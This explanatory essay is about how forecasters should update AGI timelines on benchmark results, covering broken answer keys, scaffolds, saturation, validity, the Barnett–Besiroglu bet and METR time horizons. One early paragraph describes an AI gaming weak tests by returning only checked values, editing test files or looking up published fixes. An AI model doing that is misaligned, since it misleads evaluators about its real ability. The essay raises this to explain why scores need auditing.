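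Mathematics benchmarks can have wrong answer keys. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI ultimately corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, 42% of the original set in total. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 then rose from about 35% to 72.5%, according to Digital Applied (2026). A forecaster with a 50% threshold would have wrongly recorded a failure based on GPT-5.5's original score.

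OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The reviewers judged 34.1% of tasks broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, their most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which makes a task easier to pass. If the other broken tasks, 24.7% of the total, were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. So either some of those tasks could be passed honestly, or the model passed some of them by recall or lucky guesses.

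Tests that check too little also make it easier for systems to exploit the scorer. An AI could write code that only returns the values a test checks. If it can reach the test files, it could change them, and if it has internet access, it could look up the published fix. The score won't show any of this, so someone has to read a sample of the AI's work and the record of its actions. The SWE Atlas team checked the models' tool use for attempts to look up solutions.

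### Tools, attempts and spending

The public version of o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, far below the 25% that OpenAI had announced four months earlier. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the benchmark had also changed since. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better tools, more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

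Two different scores for the same model can both be accurate, because a score depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. Brand and Denain found that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek reported 57.6% on the same benchmark for one of its models, which scored only 33% with Epoch AI's tools. A developer can also tune a model to work with one scaffold, and its performance may not carry over to the tools that customers use.

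A score also depends on the number of attempts. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems in each of its two runs, but not the same six, so it scored 13% per run and 17% if a problem counted as solved when either run succeeded. Developers can also run the whole test several times and publish the best result. A system with a 30% chance of reaching a threshold by luck on any one run has a 76% chance of reaching it at least once in four independent runs.

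A developer that publishes only its good results creates the same problem on a larger scale. It might report five benchmarks where its new model set records and leave out five where the model did no better than the old one. Forecasters can partly protect themselves by choosing the benchmark beforehand and noticing when a score is missing.

A forecaster should compare the conditions behind an announced score with the ones in their commitment. If the commitment said one attempt with standard tools, a record that took dozens of attempts doesn't count. If the announcement omits the number of attempts, the tools or the cost, the forecaster is safer treating the score as an upper limit until someone independent has run the test.

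### Saturation

MMLU is an example of a benchmark whose scores have levelled off as AI has improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023, but only to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the real ceiling is near 93%. A system that knows the right answer will lose the point when the answer key is wrong, unless it is lucky or has memorised the key.

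An extra point means much less near the top of the scale than in the middle. As scores rise, faulty questions make up a growing share of those left, so a model can gain points by guessing or remembering which answers are marked correct.

Chance variation in scores can also hide real differences between systems. If a system has a true success rate *s* and takes a test of *n* independent problems, its score has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a rate of 80% on 500 problems, that is 1.8 percentage points. Two systems' scores would need to differ by about 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The rise on SWE-bench Verified from 74.9% to 80.9% only just exceeds that margin, though comparing systems problem by problem can detect somewhat smaller differences.

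*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are that close together but far below that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model might still score higher.

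Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation by comparing the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked systems' scores with the uncertainty in those scores. To keep very large tests from dominating, they calculated the uncertainty as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of problems, so a test with 500 problems counts as having about 22. If the first and fifth systems score 80% and 73% on such a test, it counts as highly saturated, but it would fall in the lowest saturation category if all 500 problems counted. When they used the full sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the benchmarks' order changed little. The finding that about half of the benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less secure than the finding that some are more saturated than others.

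The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test sets, but only four of the 60 were private, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, as one would expect if developers keep working towards the same target.

Models have saturated recent benchmarks quickly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. All models scored under 2% when FrontierMath came out in November 2024. By June 2026, after the corrections, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88% on Tier 4, which is harder than the original set. Some tasks in MirrorCode, which asks AI to rebuild existing programs without seeing their code, were too easy before its developers had finished it.

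METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but it still saturates once a system solves most of the longest tasks, because METR can't tell how much further the system's ability extends. The hardest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to find out how long each task takes, so one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

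### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A score can pass every check described so far and still mean less than the benchmark's name suggests. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

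One of their examples is a benchmark that borrows questions from an exam taken without a calculator. The examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score won't show whether a model can do harder arithmetic. A forecaster could easily miss this, because both kinds of problem come under "mathematics".

The papers for the other 46.6% of benchmarks offered no evidence either way about validity, so the review doesn't show that those benchmarks are invalid. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and the review's coverage ends before most of the benchmarks that forecasters now argue about were released. The review is still a good reason to read a sample of a benchmark's tasks before choosing a threshold.

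Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, says on the Epoch AI podcast that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer half of GPQA's questions to have much larger effects on the economy than actually followed. Burnham replies that people expected too much of the test. A high GPQA score shows that a system can answer self-contained science questions of that kind, and Burnham thinks models that did well on it really can. GPQA didn't measure how much this ability helps a working scientist.

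### Are benchmarks doomed?

Burnham and Adamczewski both think benchmarks are still useful, and Burnham even describes the present as a golden age for them, because there is now so much more to measure. Some people disagree, because benchmarks cost more each year, saturate within months and often fail to predict what AI does in practice.

A flawed test can still rank systems correctly. Correcting errors in FrontierMath roughly doubled GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, but Digital Applied reports that the rankings stayed similar. This is more reassuring to someone choosing a model than to someone forecasting AGI, because a forecaster who uses a threshold needs to know how well the best system scores, and the errors had distorted that score.

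Researchers can also build tests that avoid the worst flaws. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026, so there were no solutions that could leak or contain errors. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, which checks the proof automatically, and every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to compare models more rigorously than the informal practice of noting whenever an AI solves one of these problems. It doesn't prevent narrow optimisation, since a developer could train heavily on similar problems. But a system that solved many of the 68 would have done something mathematicians wanted, however it was trained.

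Human judges can assess work that no program can grade. At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked Google's solutions the same way as the contestants'. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests extending this to other fields where people already judge each other's work, for example by entering AI stories in writing contests or submitting AI papers to conferences. Human judging is slow and expensive, and the results can still be uninformative, as they were at the Olympiad because of an unlucky mix of problems.

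Saturation can be informative, because if the test is sound, it means that AI has mastered the task. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that AI could fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on its own. Given what OpenAI and METR have found since, it would be safer to conclude that AI could do this in well-known Python projects, to a standard that passes the tests, which is still useful to know.

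Finally, Adamczewski suggests considering "how unhappy you'd be if you had nothing at all". Without benchmarks, forecasters would have to rely on anecdotes and company announcements, which suffer from selective reporting at least as badly and are much harder to check. This is a strong argument for continuing to build benchmarks, but it doesn't justify a large update from any particular one. METR similarly advises forecasters to treat a benchmark as one piece of evidence, not as decisive.

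### Adjusting the update

A failed check should change the two probabilities that a forecaster uses in Bayes' rule. The table continues the earlier example of a forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance. The sizes of the faults are invented.

| What the checks find | Chance of a pass with AGI by 2035 | Chance of a pass without it | AGI forecast after a pass | AGI forecast after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
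| No fault | 0.90 | 0.60 | 39% | 10% |
| Leaks, narrow training, lenient tests or repeated runs turn half of would-be failures into passes | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% | 10% |
| Strict tests or wrong answer keys reject a fifth of would-be passes | 0.72 | 0.48 | 39% | 19% |
| The threshold is above the real ceiling | 0.01 | 0.01 | 30% | 30% |
| The benchmark is so easy that almost every new system passes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 30% | 18% |

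A threshold of 95% on SWE-bench Verified would be an example of the fourth row, because the benchmark's faulty tests would keep almost any honest system below 95%, whether or not AGI was near.

Correcting the score is often better than correcting the probabilities. If someone has rerun the test on fresh problems or with a corrected answer key, the forecaster can compare the new score with the original threshold and apply the planned update in full. The table is for cases where no one has rerun the test in either way.

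A forecaster also has to avoid discounting a score twice for the same fault. By June 2025, Brand and Denain had warned that SWE-bench Verified carried a high risk of contamination. Someone who chose the benchmark after that should have allowed for contamination when estimating how likely a pass was, and can't use it again to shrink the update when a model passes. Only a fault that is worse than expected, or one they hadn't considered, justifies a further discount.

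The checks have to apply to low scores as well. FrontierMath's low scores needed the audit as much as SWE-bench Verified's high ones did. If a forecaster with a long timeline looks for leaks after every pass but never for wrong answer keys after a failure, their forecast will drift towards a later date even if the benchmark's errors are equally common in both directions.

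## Whether to reinterpret a milestone after it falls

A high score that passes every check may mean that AI is more capable than a forecaster thought, in which case AGI is probably nearer. It may instead mean that the test was easier than they thought, in which case their timeline can stay roughly where it was. The second explanation can be correct, but it is also convenient for anyone who would rather not change their mind, and critics call it moving the goalposts.

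### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who bet Litt three years later that AI would progress quickly, thought this was strongly overstated and replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. It listed seven milestones, and they offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that AI would meet no more than one of them by 1 January 2026. Anyone who preferred a 2030 deadline had to stake three times as much as Barnett and Besiroglu.

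Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against another $500 on the 2030 deadline. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

Barnett argued that the tasks would be trivial for AGI and very easy for anything a few steps short of it, so AGI could hardly be imminent while AI still failed at them. He was less specific about what success would mean, though he wrote in the discussion that he saw "a huge gap" between good benchmark results and large effects on the economy. The pair's offer included no planned update for when AI passed their benchmarks, and one commenter complained that it gave no indication of what they would do or recommend then.

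By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Both conceded well before the evidence the bet required was available. *Gemini* (2023) reported that Google's best model in December scored 53.2% on MATH, while the bet required more than 90%.

Before conceding, Barnett reviewed each milestone and criticised almost all of them. The table lists his criticisms alongside what had happened by the 2026 deadline.

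| Milestone | Barnett's criticism | By 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every one of MMLU's 57 subjects | Guessing alone earns 25%, and scores were already rising fast | Apparently not met |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent | He had ignored the trend in computing power | Probably not met |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met in September 2024 |
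| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each | Wrong programs could pass the tests | No known score near 80% |
| A gold medal at the IMO | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes with a dishwasher, at near-human speed and without breakages | None; he still thought he was right | Unclear |
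| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime | Unclear |

Two milestones were enough to lose, so the bet would have ended in July 2025 even if nobody had conceded. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its o1 model scored 94.8% on MATH. *HARP* (2024), a paper on another mathematics benchmark, notes that this score comes from a subset of 500 problems. But the score is almost five standard errors above 90%, so using a subset matters only if its problems were unusually easy. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that the Olympiad's president confirmed Google's gold-medal score. The bettors had waived the rule that the system must be open source.

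The MMLU milestone was nearly impossible to meet honestly. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 virology questions and found faults in 57. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the 100, so a perfect virologist would score only about 70%. Leading models in 2024 scored around 60% on virology overall and around 90% on the questions without faults.

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one two-thousandth of the bet's threshold. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* puts the run's cost at about $490 million. The bet's terms priced hardware by the cheapest of three large cloud companies, which could give a different figure, but the cost would have to be twice as high to affect the bet's outcome.

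The APPS milestone may have gone unmet because developers lost interest in the benchmark. A June 2025 table in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* gives GPT-4's 23.3% as the best competition-level score and lists no newer leading model. Yet o1 had already ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest site, so a 2025 model might well have passed. Barnett had commented on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market about the bet, that he might still win if people stopped publishing scores on the benchmarks he had chosen.

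### How good the criticisms were

Barnett was "quite shocked" by his own reasoning about the milestones. Some of his criticisms were very good, but others explain less than they seem to.

Barnett had believed blind guessing earned 20% on MMLU, and later learned it earns 25%. The mistake hardly affects how hard the milestone was. To score 80%, a system that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer has to know 75% of the answers if guessing earns 20%, and 73% if guessing earns 25%. Another commenter pointed out that 80% still looked difficult when non-specialists scored about 35% and GPT-3 about 45%.

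The criticism of MATH is stronger, but it also has a limit. If 80% of the problems are routine, a system that solves all of those and no others scores 80%. To score above 90%, it must also solve more than half of the harder ones. With a score of 94.8%, o1 must then have solved at least about three-quarters of them.

Barnett also overcorrected on the computing and MMLU milestones, underestimating their difficulty after first overestimating it. He observed that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, which would multiply it by 128 in three and a half years, and concluded that he would easily lose the computing milestone if the trend continued. Growth since 2020 has been slightly faster, at about five times a year, but the best public estimates still put the largest run at half the required cost. On MMLU, he didn't know that the virology section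 contained wrong answers.

In 2022, not everyone else thought the milestones looked easy either. One commenter, who worked with robots, predicted that AI wouldn't meet the MMLU, MATH, APPS or Olympiad milestones even by 2030. Another expected AI to meet all seven by 2024. On Manifold, Barnett blamed both the tests and himself, saying that his timelines had been "simply too long" and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones.

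### The argument over MATH

Barnett had already started to reinterpret one milestone in the summer of 2022, when Google's Minerva model scored just over 50% on MATH. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%, but moved his median for AGI only a few years earlier. He had just downloaded the benchmark and read the problems. Before that, he had relied on its creators, who described it as difficult, and on the harder examples that people picked for blog posts. He learned mainly that the benchmark was much easier than its reputation, and only a little about the mathematical ability of language models.

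He also noticed that the previous best score he had relied on, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, an old and fairly small model. No one had fine-tuned anything larger for the test.

One reader agreed that the result was better evidence of what existing models could already do than of new progress, but thought Barnett should still shorten his timeline significantly. The reader was right, because Barnett's two observations have opposite effects. If the problems are easy, solving them is weak evidence of ability. But if the old score was low because researchers had tested a weak model, then AI had already been closer to doing mathematics than the score suggested. Anyone who had based a long timeline partly on that 6.9% now had less reason to keep it.

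The reader offered a second bet at the same odds, using a test closer to what Barnett had thought MATH measured. Barnett was sympathetic but knew of no other good dataset. He then declined, saying that he had been too careless the first time and didn't want to put effort into finding a replacement. That is understandable, but his refusal left open whether he thought MATH in particular was a bad test or would have called any test bad once AI passed it.

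Barnett's timelines eventually changed a great deal. In December 2022, in *Updating my AI timelines*, he gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI, which he defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year, or something equally significant. Benchmark scores were only part of the reason. Because of ChatGPT, he had come to see long chains of reasoning as a weaker barrier than he had thought, and he had built a forecasting model whose median was 2037. He had also cut his estimate of regulatory delays from 20 years to between three and ten.

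After Barnett conceded the bet in 2023, another reader told him that conceding wasn't enough. The reader argued that the bet had been meant to test the claim that AI would become dangerous within three to seven years, so forecasters should now believe that claim and expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that it depended on what one meant by AGI.

| What counts as AGI | Barnett's earlier median | Median in 2023 | Cut in the remaining wait, seen from 2023 |
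|---|---|---|---|
| AI that scores very highly on college exams | About 2030 | 2025 | 7 years to 2 |
| AI that radically transforms the human condition | About 2070 | 2047 | 47 years to 24 |

The median for transformation moved by more years, but the remaining wait shrank by a larger share for exams, about 70% compared with 50%. This pattern would fit a forecaster who thought the benchmarks were good evidence about exams and weaker evidence about the economy. Barnett had stated that view in April 2022, before he had any result to explain away.

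The reader's conclusion was too strong, because losing an even-odds bet can't prove the other side's view, but it should still change the loser's estimate. Suppose someone who gives short timelines a 10% chance bets that AI will meet fewer than two of the milestones. They think AI has a 95% chance of meeting at least two if timelines are short, and a 45% chance if they are long, which makes the bet even. Losing should raise their 10% to 19%, and winning should lower it to 1%.

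### Aaronson's "No backsies"

Under Aaronson's test, people judge today's news by whether their earlier selves would have found it momentous, which leaves much less room for excuses. In September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, he judged that his 2006 self would have seen the news as the beginning of an AI singularity, a period of runaway AI progress that transforms the world. He concluded that he therefore had to accept that view now.

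Aaronson describes his position as the conservative, sceptical view of 2006, updated for what has happened since. He compares it to his answer when people ask how he, as a Jew, gets along with evangelical Christians in Texas. They believe that Jews must accept Christ when he returns or go to hell, and Aaronson says that accepting Christ only *after* he returns sounds like a great deal. In the same way, sceptics about AI, who once had to be persuaded by arguments and extrapolations, now only have to believe the news.

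The test is valuable because one's earlier self didn't know which excuse would later be useful. It is especially hard to evade when several signs appear together, because dismissing them all requires a separate excuse for each.

But the test gives only the direction of an update. Sceptics in 2006 rarely attached a probability to "wake me up when *that* happens", so we can't work out from their words whether the probability of AGI by 2035 should now be 40% or 90%. People also misremember what they used to think, usually in their own favour, so a written commitment is better than an imagined conversation with one's past self.

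In an earlier post, *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson partly defended his past scepticism. He argued that Yudkowsky, who had warned him, expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, not such advances from making neural networks bigger, and that hardly anyone else foresaw the progress that began around 2012 either. One can accept this defence and still apply the later test, because an excusable mistake needs correcting as much as any other.

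### Chess and the case for reinterpreting

Sometimes the person who set a milestone was wrong about what the task requires. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would beat everyone at it. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. The AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had similarly written in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

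If a reader in 1979 who agreed with Hofstadter had learned that Deep Blue would win in 1997, they would have concluded that machines would have general intelligence by then. Under "no backsies", they would have had to keep that false belief. It was better to conclude that chess required less than people had thought, which anyone could check by looking at how the machine worked.

Go is a harder case. The essay *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* describes how a Go program starts as a learning algorithm and, after playing itself a huge number of times, becomes a Go-playing algorithm that can't play chess. Someone who said in 2016 that AlphaGo could only play Go was therefore right about the program, but would have been wrong to ignore it, because the learning method wasn't limited to Go. Within two years its developer, DeepMind, had used a version of that method to master chess.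 Aaronson now counts AlphaGo as the first sign of what came later.

A forecaster who calls a test too easy should look at the method as well as the system. Deep Blue's method worked mainly because chess suits search. A narrow system built with a widely useful method is still a reason to shorten a timeline, though a weaker one than a general system.

### Dividing the surprise

A forecaster doesn't have to choose one explanation. They can give each a probability and let further evidence change it.

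Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance that AI has the broad reasoning ability a mathematics test is meant to measure, a 15% chance that the test is easier than it looks, and a 70% chance that neither is true. This ignores the possibility that both are true, to keep the arithmetic simple. AI has an 80% chance of passing if either is true and a 5% chance if neither is. The forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if AI already has the ability and a 25% chance if it doesn't, or about 30% overall.

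After a system passes a benchmark, researchers test it on other tasks that require the same ability but that nobody trained it for. It has an 80% chance of doing well on them if it has the ability, and a 30% chance if it doesn't.

| Result so far | AI has the ability | Test was easy | Neither | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% | 70% | 30% |
| Pass | 44% | 44% | 13% | 40% |
| Pass, then success on untouched tasks | 67% | 25% | 7% | 49% |
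| Pass, then failure on untouched tasks | 18% | 63% | 18% | 31% |

The pass makes both explanations more likely without favoring either. A forecaster who leaves AGI at 30% after the pass implies that the probability of the ability is still 15%, although the pass has nearly tripled it. One who attributes the pass entirely to an easy test should lower the forecast to 25%, which would mean that AI's success had lengthened their timeline. That can be right, but only with evidence about the test beyond the pass itself. The failure on untouched tasks is the sort of evidence that justifies returning almost to the original forecast.

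### Evidence that separates the explanations

Results on other mathematics tests give mixed evidence about whether a high score on MATH was a meaningful milestone. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.5% on MATH but solved 58.1% of the problems in *HARP*, and only 9.6% of those at the hardest of its six levels. This supports Barnett's view that a model could do very well on MATH without being very good at mathematics. But o1, the model that passed 90% on MATH, also averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a harder exam for strong American high-school students, where OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. A forecaster who had dismissed MATH as easy needed to reconsider after that result.

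Tasks outside mathematics are a stricter test. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* reports that the reasoning models of that period improved a lot at mathematics, logic and coding, but still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company had thought that skill at easily checked tasks might spread quickly to other work. When it didn't, they ruled out one route to very rapid progress and lengthened their AGI timeline. By January 2026 many people thought that newer systems such as Claude Opus 4.5 were already changing this, so the employee's update may have been wrong, though it was a reasonable response to what they had seen.

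How a system solved the problems can also affect how much someone should update. The easiest problem at the 2025 Olympiad depends on noticing that one line must cover a side of a triangle. A human can then finish the main step in a sentence. The AI systems proved the same step correctly but used paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to a lack of spatial intuition. Someone who had expected a gold medal to show human-like insight could reasonably update less, but someone who cared only whether AI could produce correct proofs would have no reason to.

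Finally, a forecaster should check what earlier systems could do. Two months before the Olympiad, Google announced that a Gemini model had solved a US national contest problem rated harder than any that AI systems later solved at the Olympiad. The Olympiad results should have been much less surprising to anyone who knew this. Epoch AI adds that people who didn't know AI could solve problems this difficult should certainly update.

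### What an excuse should cost

An excuse for discounting one milestone usually applies to others. Barnett misjudged MATH because he relied on its reputation and hadn't read the problems. A forecaster who finds this problem with one test should suspect every other test they chose the same way. Suppose they have four milestones left and gave each a 20% chance of falling by the deadline. If the excuse implies that 40% is a more realistic figure, they should now expect AI to reach one or two of the four, when before they expected it would probably reach one at most. They should also plan to update less on each one that falls.

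This stops people from using the same excuse indefinitely. Suppose a forecaster has explained away five milestones in a row as easier than they looked. If each had an independent 20% chance of being that easy, the chance that all five were is about 1 in 3,000. It is much more likely that AI is improving faster than the forecaster thinks, or that they are bad at judging what a task requires. If they are bad at judging tasks, they can't put much trust in the sixth milestone, or in their feeling that whatever AI still can't do must be hard.

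The forecaster should also name a replacement straight away, with a threshold and a planned update, before anyone has a result on it. Replacing MATH with a harder test is an improvement if the forecaster will act on the new result, but otherwise it repeats the shell game Aaronson complains about.

Choosing between the explanations before the feat happens is better still. In the comments on *Updating my AI timelines*, a sceptic criticised another commenter's detailed story of AI progress up to 2026, noting that in late 2022 no GPT model could order a USB stick online. The story's author expected that to work by 2024, and asked whether the sceptic believed that AI wouldn't do what the story described by 2026, or that it would but AGI still wouldn't be near. The author had already committed to saying that AGI was very near if 2026 looked roughly like the story.

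## Updating on a trend instead of a single threshold

A forecaster who waits for a single milestone may learn little for years and then have to revise their timeline all at once. Some forecasters instead follow a measure that rises with almost every new model. They extrapolate its past growth a few months ahead and adjust their timeline when the next model scores above or below the projection. A higher score can still count against short timelines if the gain is smaller than they predicted.

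In January 2026, the best AI could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra had concluded from this rate of progress that her forecast was much too conservative, even though no model had reached 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

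Most benchmarks can't support this kind of forecast for long. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that we can't predict benchmark scores for the AI of 2035, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge it. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long they take people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

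### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR begins by timing people on its tasks. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average.) Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate. The people come to each task without background knowledge, so a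 two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

Each AI model then gets tools and six attempts at every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

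where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the odds of success are four to one.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These are about 2.5 doublings apart, so each doubling of task length divides GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8. Extending the same curve would put its 99% horizon at around 30 seconds. METR doesn't report that figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

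Task length is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The human times are also uncertain. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes some tasks look quicker than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis and found that including those failures raises AI horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder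 tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

### From a doubling time to a date

To estimate the doubling time, METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. Each step on the vertical axis is a doubling, so a line that climbs two steps a year means a doubling time of six months. For models released up to March 2025, steady doubling fitted the data much better than either growth by a fixed number of hours each year or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

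The estimated doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. With the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, it was 196 days since 2019, but about 131 days for models since 2023. An estimate based on only a couple of models can be badly misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its time horizon, which would suggest a doubling time of two months.

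*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The faster pace has continued so far. METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

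Turning this into a date takes one more formula:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and the target is a month of work, or about 167 hours. The target is 4.2 times that horizon, or 2.1 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach the target in a little over seven months, in April 2027. With the 196-day doubling time, it would take until October 2027.

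Each new model provides early evidence about the forecast, though the evidence is often weak. Suppose two forecasters agree on a time horizon of 40 hours today, but one expects it to double every 3.6 months and the other every 6.4 months (196 days). After six months, the first expects about 127 hours and the second about 77, a difference of 0.7 doublings. METR's wide 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If the next measurement is as imprecise and is exactly 127 hours, it favours the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. If they instead wait a year and the result again matches the first forecast, the ratio is about 3.4.

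### Whether the tasks can still measure the newest models

METR's older tasks can't measure the newest models well. Most of the tasks used for the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By August, it still had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

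The November update added much longer tasks, which make a figure of about 40 hours more credible than it would have been in the spring. METR remains cautious. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Changing the tasks also complicates comparisons over time, since part of a jump may come from the new tasks rather than the new model.

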